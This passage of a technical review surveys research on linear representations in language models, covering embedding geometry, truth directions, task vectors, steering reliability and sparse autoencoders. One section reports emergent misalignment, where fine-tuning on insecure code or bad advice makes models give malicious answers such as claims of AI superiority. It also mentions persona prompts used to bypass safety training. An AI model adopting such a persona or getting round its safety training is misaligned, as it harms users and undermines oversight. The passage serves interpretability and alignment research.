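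The logarithm matters here because the raw ratios in the table contain a further pattern, the product g·r, which is the exclusive-or of the two attributes. This pattern adds a third coordinate of 0.69 for "king" and "woman" and −0.69 for "queen" and "man". King − man + woman then has a third coordinate of 2.08, far from queen's −0.69. Korchinski and colleagues also found that analogies worked better with logarithms than with raw ratios in embeddings built from Wikipedia.

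Real languages do not have a word for every combination of attributes, and their word co-occurrence counts are noisy. In a simulation with 12 attributes, the researchers kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removed more than 97% of the matrix, and added noise to what remained. The embeddings still completed analogies very accurately.

When Korchinski and colleagues set the entries in the Wikipedia matrix for the word pairs that illustrate an analogy to zero, accuracy on analogies barely changed. The gender of "king" also affects how often it occurs with every other gendered word. In the model, the eigenvalue for an attribute grows in proportion to the number of words, while deleting the pairs can shift it only by something like the square root of that number, which is 64 for 4,096 words.

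The model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes arranged in a hierarchy. Nava and Wyart partly fill this gap by deriving hierarchies from co-occurrence, using different assumptions.

### Seasons form a square, and years a rippled line

Karkada and colleagues replace the two-valued attributes with a position on a line, a circle or a map. They assume that how strongly two words are associated depends only on the distance between their positions, so April and June should be as strongly associated as September and November. In Wikipedia, the counts for months and for years fit this assumption well, and the association falls roughly exponentially with distance.

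The four seasons are the smallest useful example. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the eigenvectors are:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.8 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.4 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2 |

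The first eigenvector again gives every word the same coordinate. The next two, scaled to length one and multiplied by √1, put spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71). These points are the corners of a square, with the seasons in calendar order around it. The last eigenvector bends the square slightly by moving spring and autumn 0.22 above its plane and summer and winter 0.22 below.

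Two equally strong binary attributes would also put four words at the corners of a square, so four points cannot distinguish the two theories. Twelve months can, because two binary attributes allow only four combinations, whereas a continuous variable can place twelve words at 30° intervals.

For N evenly spaced words on a cycle, with word i at angle θᵢ, the vectors are

wᵢ = √(2/N) · (√λ₁ cos θᵢ, √λ₁ sin θᵢ, √λ₂ cos 2θᵢ, √λ₂ sin 2θᵢ, …)

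The first two coordinates form a circle, like the ones Engels and colleagues found in language models. The next two coordinates go round twice as fast. If the association falls exponentially with distance, faster waves have smaller eigenvalues, so they appear as ripples on the circle.

Years do not repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve. If the association between two years falls slowly as the gap between them grows, the first coordinate is about half a wave, which rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest. The second is about a full wave, which separates the middle of the period from both ends. Later coordinates are shorter waves, which add ripples to the curve.

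A linear probe can still read the year from this curve by adding the waves together in proportions that approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced values on a cycle, the squared error of the best probe using r dimensions shrinks at least about as fast as 1/r. For places on a map, the corresponding rate is 1/√r. This theory of curves therefore predicts that linear probes for dates and latitudes will succeed.

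The predicted shapes appeared both in word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The departures from the theory also make sense. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss, so those years do not relate to their neighbours in the usual way. The word vector for "May" is out of place because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer, which a theory of fixed word vectors cannot explain.

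### Removing the evidence that months occur together

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often the months occur near one another by setting every month–month entry in the matrix to zero. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but it is a milder change, because deleting those sentences would also have reduced the months' counts with other words.

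They then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months, leaving out May, still lay around a circle in the correct order. The dot products between their vectors were close to the month–month values that the researchers had removed.

Other words contain the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the zeros exactly, but one with 1,000 dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns in the whole matrix, and the time of year is one of them. In a smaller test, the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover it.

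Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable t, the time of year. Each seasonal word i has a time tᵢ around which it is most common:

P(i | t) = Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is largest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over t gives

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

for some function K. The association now depends only on the distance between the two words' times, which was previously an assumption. The eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while removing the month–month entries changes only 144 numbers, however large the vocabulary is.

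The circle does not depend on sentences that list the months in order. This robustness, which the king–queen analogy shares, makes the theory more plausible for real text. But the experiment used word embeddings, so it does not show that a transformer trained without such sentences would also form a circle.

### Predicting the next word

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the co-occurrence approach to next-word prediction and finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* instead treats next-word prediction as inference about hidden yes-or-no concepts, where each combination of concepts corresponds to one word. For example, the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a" shows that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. A word's score is the dot product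 of a context vector f and a word vector g, as in the last layer of a real model.

Jiang and his colleagues give two reasons why a concept would get a constant direction. One concerns odds. Suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the odds between "king" and "queen" are the same as the odds between "man" and "woman". The logarithm of the odds is the difference between two scores, so every such context satisfies

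f·(g(king) − g(queen)) = f·(g(man) − g(woman))

The two differences are then identical in every direction that these contexts can detect. The condition holds if the concepts are independent, which is a strong assumption for real text. For example, a sentence about a medieval army makes male words more likely without determining the gender of the next word.

The other reason comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. After "She became the", the model should give "king" a probability near zero. The softmax function never reaches zero, so training can keep increasing the difference between the scores for "queen" and "king". Let Δ be the vector from a male word to its female counterpart, and let w₁ and w₀ be the vectors of contexts that settle the gender as female and male. In a simplified version of the training loss, each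 pair of words contributes

exp(−Δ·w₁) + exp(Δ·w₀)

This function is the same for king–queen as for man–woman. Gradient descent keeps lengthening each Δ and turns it toward a direction that depends on w₁ and w₀ but not on where Δ started. The Δs for all the pairs therefore become parallel.

This proof keeps the context vectors fixed and considers only contexts that determine the value of a single concept. A companion proof lets the context vectors change too, but assumes that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. In simulations with three to seven randomly related concepts, the directions for each concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. In LLaMA-2, the step from French to Spanish contexts aligned better with related word directions than with unrelated ones, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations. Jiang and his colleagues suggest this may be partly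 because abstract concepts do not necessarily lie in a one-dimensional space.

### When training stops short of perfect alignment

Alignment in real networks is often well below the perfect alignment in these proofs. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study how alignment changes during training, using two binary concepts, shape and colour. They measure the cosine α between the change in representation from a red circle to a red square and the change from a blue circle to a blue square. If α is 1, shape has a single direction.

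The alignment depends on how strongly the exclusive-or of shape and colour appears in the data compared with shape alone. Call this ratio νₓ for the network's inputs and νᵧ for its target outputs. For a two-layer network without non-linear functions, the researchers prove that α ends at

α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

If the targets contain no exclusive-or, νᵧ is zero and the alignment is perfect. If νₓ = 1 and νᵧ = 0.25, the square root is 0.5 and α is only 0.33. The network still represents both concepts, but a probe trained to recognise squares among red objects will do worse on blue ones.

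Yang and colleagues also prove that two common non-linear functions, including the ReLU, weaken the alignment. Removing non-linear functions improved the alignment and the transfer of linear probes in Gemma 4, a newer Google model, and in an image model. This complicates Elhage and colleagues' argument that directions suit the way neurons compute, because the neurons' non-linear functions also make directions less consistent.

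The length of training matters too. Most long passages occur only once in the training data, so the model sees just one correct next token for each. The theory of neural collapse predicts that, with enough training on such data, the model's representations of contexts will reflect only which token comes next. In experiments with small artificial languages, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found that transformers first organised contexts by their shared hidden properties and only later collapsed into the predicted arrangement. If large models behave the same way, their semantic geometry may exist partly because training ends before the collapse. A proof about unlimited training could then describe a stage that these models don't reach.

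### How a truth direction forms in two phases

A truth direction is harder to explain than a gender direction, because no particular words mark a statement as true. Yet linear probes can separate true from false statements in many models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a truth direction helps a model predict text because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. After reading that the moon landing was a hoax, a model should assign a higher probability to the text also calling the Earth flat.

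One test of the premise used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event really happened. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

The researchers then trained small transformers on sequences made of a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise, both were random. A model that has worked out whether the first attribute is correct can predict the second one better. If there are many possible attributes, the average saving is

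−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

Even this small benefit was enough to produce a truth direction. A one-layer model with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99 learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them confidently even after a false statement. A linear probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute on false sequences. When every training sequence was true, this model never developed a truth direction.

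The order makes sense because the model can detect a wrong attribute only after it has learned the correct one. In a simplified version of the network, the attention layer combines the subject and attribute so that they cancel if they match. Suppose a true statement leaves nothing, while a false one leaves a vector of length 2 whose direction depends on the words. Both also contain a shared component of length 1, perpendicular to the rest. The false vectors point in many directions around the true ones, so no flat boundary separates the two groups. The network then rescales every vector to length 1, which keeps the shared component at 1 for true statements but shrinks it to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 for false ones. A threshold along that component now separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their simplified network has no linear boundary without this rescaling.

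Small transformers trained on ordinary factual sentences went through the same two phases. Llama 3 8B also behaved as the theory predicts. The probability it assigned to a correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding, at layer 11, the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences tended to raise that probability again. These tests support the idea that the model uses a truth direction to adjust to unreliable text. They do not show that Llama forms the direction through the same cancellation, which Ravfogel and colleagues say is probably not the only possible mechanism.

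### Relations become linear when their terms are common

These theories do not explain why a model represents some factual relations linearly but not others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training data. They studied 25 relations, such as a country's largest city and a company's chief executive. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from subject to answer, the same type of map that Sakata and colleagues later used for hierarchies.

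They gave each map a causality score, which is the share of edits based on it that made the model give another subject's answer. For example, an edit might make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. For OLMo, an open model with public training data, they did this at eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

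The causality score correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer occurred together (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) occurred. Relations above a certain average count almost always scored over 0.9, even early in training.

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

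The smaller model needed more examples, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The counts are not strict minimums, since some rarer relations also had good linear maps.

A model can also answer correctly about a relation without representing it this way. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. These stars and constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls such facts. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists these rare relations as cases where no representation was found, which is more accurate than calling them non-linear.

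The thresholds are probably compatible with the finding that analogies survive the removal of their own word pairs, because gender affects thousands of words and a model can infer it from those that remain. By contrast, the model has to learn which constellation contains Arcturus from the few sequences that mention both the star and its constellation, because hardly anything else in a text reveals this fact.

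The evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data. Common relations may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how predictable the answers are. Comparing the same relation at successive stages of training, as its count rises, helps somewhat, but the model also improves in other ways during training. A stronger test would be to train two models on the same text, but with thousands more examples of a rare relation added for one of them.

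### What the theories assume

| Theory | Assumed concept | Other main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korchinski and colleagues | Two-valued attributes | Attributes affect co-occurrence independently | Parallelograms of word vectors |
| Karkada and colleagues | A position on a line, circle or map | Association depends only on distance | Circles and rippled curves |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two-valued concepts | One word per combination; equal odds or a simplified loss | Parallel directions in the last layer |
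| Yang and colleagues | Two two-valued concepts | A network simple enough to solve | Directions that may be only partly aligned |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | A statement is true or false | True statements cluster; the network rescales its vectors | A linear boundary between true and false |

Four of these theories assume that concepts are binary and prove that, under certain conditions, such concepts would produce directions. They therefore cannot show that the concepts in a language model are binary. Finding a direction would not show this either, because a graded quantity such as temperature can also have one. A circle of months does not refute these theories, because the time of year is not a binary variable. Korchinski and colleagues say that their model extends easily to attributes with more than two values, but those values would still be separate categories.

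This assumption can affect the evidence as well as the proofs, as in research on truth. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data, each sequence is either true or random. In the news articles, annotators had also marked some events as probable or possible, but the researchers kept only the certain judgments. Neither dataset could therefore show whether a model would represent degrees of reliability if the text contained them. The main assumption of the theory of circles is easier to check because it concerns word counts, which researchers can measure before they look at any model.

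## Whether complex behaviour reduces to a single direction

A single direction could plausibly represent a property as simple as "this text is in French". Some researchers make the bolder claim that a single direction can also control what a model does with a text, such as translating it or giving harmful advice about it.

### One vector in place of examples

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will continue with "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023) tested whether models compress such examples into one vector. They ran a model on the examples followed by an unrelated word, "Plum →", and saved a middle layer's activation at the last arrow. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the activation at the arrow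 with the saved one, which they called a task vector. Across 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without examples or a task vector, they kept 10–20%.

A task vector could override the examples in a prompt. When the examples showed finding the next letter but the researchers inserted the vector for capitalising, the model capitalised 77% of the time.

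Because a task vector is a whole activation, it could contain any number of features. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, came closer to a single direction by adding a vector to the activation instead of replacing it. They gave GPT-J prompts in which the examples had shuffled answers, and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on correct prompts. They then picked the ten heads, out of 448, that did most to restore the right answer across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

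v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

Adding the vector v at layer 9 raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. A similar vector raised Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that each model could answer when given ten examples.

The function vector for antonyms can't do the task by itself. If adding a vector v were enough to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", v would equal both cold − hot and hot − cold, so it would have to be zero. Yet one function vector makes the model produce antonyms in both directions. Adding it in a late layer has much less effect, which suggests that the model needs the layers after the insertion to compute the antonym. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure the model already has. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that function vectors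 work best on tasks the model can already partly do without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 in six models.

### Tasks on which one vector fails

Some tasks need more than one vector, even if the model learns them easily from examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined pairs of opposite tasks. In one, the model had to switch the case of each letter. Each cell below gives Llama 7B's accuracy with ten examples, then with a task vector.

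| Task | Forward | Backward | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100%, 91% | 100%, 99% | 100%, 55% |
| English to French | 83%, 84% | 82%, 70% | 54%, 35% |
| Present to past tense | 98%, 91% | 99%, 96% | 52%, 33% |

The letter task gives the clearest evidence, because the model solved the mixed version perfectly from examples. With the task vector, it still produced the right letter but chose upper or lower case almost at random. The other mixed tasks were hard for the model even with examples, so the vector accounts for only part of its errors on them.

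Dong and colleagues explain the failure by proposing that a task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the real ones. With this one example, a simplified transformer can apply only a matrix W of rank one, whose outputs are all multiples of one vector. If W turns x into y and y back into x, both are outputs, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c², which must equal 1, so y is either x or −x. The task vector scored 98% on copying, which fits the case y = x. On antonyms, which the researchers liken to y = −x, it scored 73%, compared with 83% from examples.

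The theory can't fully explain Llama's behaviour. A rank-one matrix could not capitalise 26 letters, because its outputs would all lie on one line. The model must therefore compute most of the mapping itself, which fits the idea that the vector selects a procedure.

Tasks with several steps are also difficult to capture in a single vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested 14 simple tasks on Google's Gemma 3 models in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. On two of them, counting the colours or the fruits in a short list, task vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy the models had with 32 examples. When a prompt asked for different tasks on successive words, the vector usually restored only the first task. The models seem to prepare each later task at the comma just before its answer.

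Success also depends on the model. In Nadaf's tests, function vectors for plurals worked 85–100% of the time, while those for reversing a word worked 3–39% of the time. A vector for naming a word's broader category worked 90% of the time in Gemma 2 9B but 9% in Llama 3.1 8B. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested task vectors, function vectors and a third method on up to 36 models. Many models did not improve, and some got worse.

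### A direction for misalignment

Misalignment is a more surprising candidate for a single direction, because it covers many kinds of behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports also causes it. The resulting models assert, for example, that AI is superior to humans or that women are biologically inferior. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

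The same researchers looked for a direction behind the change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, after which 18.8% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, according to GPT-4o acting as judge. They collected aligned and misaligned answers, averaged the activations over all the answer tokens in each group, and took the difference:

v = average on misaligned answers − average on aligned answers

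Anything that varies in the same way within both groups cancels out in this difference, but any other systematic difference between the groups remains. For example, if misaligned answers mention money more often, v will partly point towards money.

The calculation gives one vector for each of the model's 48 layers. Adding a vector from one of the central layers to the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. To test the reverse, the researchers removed the direction from the activations of fine-tuned models:

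h′ = h − (v̂·h)v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one, so h′ has no component along v. The models were fine-tuned with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the original weights.

| Fine-tuned model | Direction removed | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 9 adapters | Its own, a different one in each layer | 11.25% | 0% |
| Medical, 9 adapters | Its own, one for all layers | 11.25% | 1% |
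| Extreme sports, 336 adapters | One from the medical model with 9 adapters | 20.2% | 4.5% |

The last row is the best evidence of a shared representation because the direction came from a model with different training data and far fewer adapters.

Yet the researchers warn against concluding that there is a single misalignment direction. They also induced misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, which adds (a·x)b to the residual stream. Only the strength a·x depends on the text, so fine-tuning in effect learns a steering vector b. The cosine between b and the difference of means at the same layer was only 0.04, so the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, although both cause misalignment. For comparison, two random directions in this model's 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.014.

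One possible explanation is that both vectors contain the same relevant direction along with a lot of noise. When the researchers removed the difference-of-means direction from b, misalignment fell by 30%. That is a large effect for a component that makes up about 0.2% of b's squared length (0.04²). But removing the same direction from the model's activations at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%, so b must also work in some other way. The other possibility is that later layers turn different vectors into similar ones. The changes the two vectors caused downstream had a cosine similarity of up to 0.42.

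In the fine-tuned medical model with nine adapters, six adapters were linked to misalignment in general, while two others seemed to specialise in bad medical advice.

### Why fine-tuning finds the general solution

A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only on medical questions. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026) shows that this narrow solution exists and also has a linear representation. Learning it required adding a KL divergence term to the training loss to penalise changes in the model's output probabilities. Without this term, fine-tuning produced the general solution.

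In a comparison of the two solutions, the general one reached a lower loss, was more robust to perturbations and had more influence on the model's predictions for pre-training text. Both solutions have a linear representation, so linearity alone can't explain why models generalise so broadly. The general solution is easier to learn and more stable. This is plausibly because the narrow solution has to combine two conditions, giving bad advice and limiting it to medical questions, while the general one can use a distinction the model already makes.

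Two findings in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. The researchers tried several learning schedules for one narrow dataset but found no strong run that stayed better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how aligned it would be on particular questions.

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used sparse autoencoders to compare feature activity before and after fine-tuning, and found several "misaligned persona" features. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment also predicted whether a model would become misaligned. According to the 2025 version of the paper, the pre-training documents that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable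 characters. It also activates on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving the assistant a new character. The researchers therefore think it represents a type of character, not a single trait.

This would explain how one direction can affect both medical advice and opinions about women, since pre-training text contains characters who are bad in many ways. But Wang and colleagues found several such features, so their results do not show that misalignment reduces to one direction either.

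The behaviour may be less stable than these accounts suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately, but response length largely explained this. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The researchers also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. The length effect is a reason to check response length in other cases of fast recovery, such as Wang and colleagues' finding that a few hundred harmless examples restore alignment.

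*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The percentages for Qwen depend on such choices, though a fall from 20.2% to 4.5% under one fixed rule is harder to attribute to them. The paper also describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still contested.

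### Several directions for truth

Truth is another case where one direction may not be enough, even though Ravfogel and colleagues showed how training could produce a single linear boundary between true and false statements. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for a whole set of directions that would change a model's judgment of simple facts. They defined a cone as all the combinations

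λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the vectors v₁ to vₖ are perpendicular and have length one. If truth had a two-dimensional cone, every direction between v₁ and v₂ should affect the model's judgment.

The researchers gave models statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and restricted the answers to "Yes" and "No". They then used gradient descent to find vectors that met three conditions: adding the vector should make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, removing it should make the model answer "No" to true statements, and answers to unrelated instructions should change little. For each cone, they tested 64 random combinations of its vectors and measured how often removing a combination made a correct answer wrong.

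| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

The three larger models seem to have cones with at least five dimensions. In Gemma 2 9B, the cone's first axis had a cosine of only 0.12 to 0.23 with the usual difference of means between true and false statements. Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference of means captures only one facet of truth. The other axes had cosines of around 10⁻⁹ with it. Random directions in this model would typically have cosines of about 0.017, so the search procedure probably made these axes perpendicular to the difference of means. If so, their small overlap comes from the procedure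 rather than the model, but it is still informative that cones containing them work.

A more serious problem is that in this experiment the correct answer is always "Yes" for a true statement and "No" for a false one. A direction that means "answer yes" would therefore meet both conditions about true and false statements without representing truth. When models could answer freely, they sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein" after an edit, but an "answer yes" direction would explain this equally well. Questions such as "Is it false that Paris is in France?", where the fact is true but the correct answer is "No", could distinguish the two explanations.

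The method found no usable cone for sentiment or toxicity. Researchers also disagree about whether one direction or several control refusal. Yu and colleagues note that finding several directions for truth would not prove that models represent truth non-linearly, since a cone lies within a linear subspace.

### When steering vectors are unreliable

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions. For each set, he computed a steering vector from 250 questions by averaging the difference between the activation when the answer showed the target behaviour and the activation when it did not. On 500 other questions, steering changed the scores in the intended direction on average, but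 it made the target answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

Two geometric measures predicted how well steering would work. The first is the average cosine between each question's difference Δ and the steering vector s. If the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel, and s becomes short compared with a typical Δ. A typical Δ was about twice as long as s in the most steerable sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable sets. If all the differences in a set had equal lengths, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even in the most steerable sets, a typical question's difference would then be about 60° from the steering vector.

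The other measure is how well activations for the two kinds of answer separate along s:

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √(½(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average positions of the two groups along s, and σ₁² and σ₀² are their variances. A large d′ means that a fixed step along s can move most activations from one group into the other. If the groups overlap, the same step will be too long for some activations and unnecessary for others.

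A classifier could completely separate the two groups even in a set where steering worked badly. This is only weak evidence that the behaviour has a direction, because a flat boundary can almost always split 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, however they are labelled.

Braun also computed s using seven types of prompt, some with added instructions or examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 across prompt types, but no type was clearly better, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others. He concludes that steering fails mainly because of how the model represents the behaviour, which one fixed vector may approximate badly. These results are correlations from one model, and he notes that they do not prove what causes the failures.

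### Why steering does not locate a behaviour

Reliable steering shows that adding a vector is sufficient to change a behaviour, but not that the model represents the behaviour along that vector. Suppose a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with a vector b. Adding any vector v with a positive b·v increases the result. If b is (1, 0), then adding (1, 1) or (1, −1) increases it equally, although these two vectors are perpendicular to each other and neither is parallel to b.

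Nadaf cites an experiment that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour. A single direction b could account for this, since 800 perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√800, or about 0.035, with b. So the number of steering vectors found does not show how many dimensions a behaviour has, and the same caution applies to cones.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) took steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment and added a random perpendicular vector of length one to each. In both a Llama and a Qwen model, the effect of steering changed by a negligible amount, about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. If the original vector also had length one, the new one would point 45° away from it, so researchers could not tell from behaviour alone which of the two the model uses.

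Decoding information from activations does not settle the question either. In the Gemma 3 experiments, a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at many prompt tokens, but inserting most of those activations into a new prompt did not make the model perform the task. Nadaf found the reverse in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model. In these, the function vector produced correct answers, although applying the unembedding matrix to the unsteered activations rarely placed the answer among the top ten tokens at any layer. A small non-linear probe found the answer in five of these ten cases.

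Removing a direction is a stronger test than adding one, because it can show that a behaviour depends on the direction. In several fine-tuned models, removing the misalignment direction showed that misaligned answers depend on it. But the original Qwen chat model also gave misaligned answers when researchers added the vector, so it must already have been able to write sexist arguments and dangerous advice, an ability stored in its weights rather than in the vector.

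## Whether sparsity belongs to the model or to the method

The main evidence that activations are sparse comes from sparse autoencoders, which described each token in Claude 3 Sonnet with fewer than 300 features out of as many as 33 million. But researchers train these autoencoders to give sparse descriptions, so the autoencoders would give them even if a model's activations were not sparse.

### What the training objective imposes

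The standard objective adds a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, to the reconstruction error. Take one dictionary vector v of length one that is perpendicular to the others, and let a = v·h be the activation's reading along it. The best strength z for this feature minimises

(a − z)² + λz, with z ≥ 0

The solution is z = a − λ/2 if a is above λ/2, and zero otherwise. Suppose λ is 1 and a graded feature takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. The feature is present on every input, but the optimal z is zero on half of them.

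A common newer type, the TopK autoencoder, fixes the number of active features instead of using a penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With k = 64, it describes every token with 64 features, even if the activations are random noise. Researchers therefore choose the number of active features rather than measure it. They can measure how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds activations with that many features, and compare the result with suitable controls.

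Sparse training can also hide features that are present. Suppose a model represents "lion" and "starts with L" along perpendicular vectors of length one, and the token "lion" has both features at strength 1. Describing the token with two features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single dictionary vector halfway between the two directions can describe it with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. The "starts with L" feature then stays off on "lion", although it responds to other words that start with L. The model has two active features but only one is active in the autoencoder, so the activation looks sparser than it is. Researchers call this effect absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025) illustrate it with "lion" in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and credit it to David Chanin and colleagues. A related effect is splitting,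 in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

One control is to train autoencoders on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge which highlighted tokens really activated the feature.

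In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but in smaller models the random networks scored lower. The researchers also fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so a repeated word got a different input each time. The autoencoders then usually rebuilt the activations much less accurately, and explanations did little better than chance, so autoencoders do not find explainable features in all data.

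The random networks may look sparse because text is sparse. If the input is a sparse sum, h = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z

A sum with the same strengths but new directions is exactly as sparse as the original. In toy experiments, random networks with non-linear functions even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

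In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Bricken and colleagues also saw many single-token features in their one-layer control. Training therefore seems to produce more abstract features, but some of the sparsity exists before training starts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder. They left the dictionary vectors at their random starting values in one version, and did the same in another with the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature is active. They trained the rest of each autoencoder as usual on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features.

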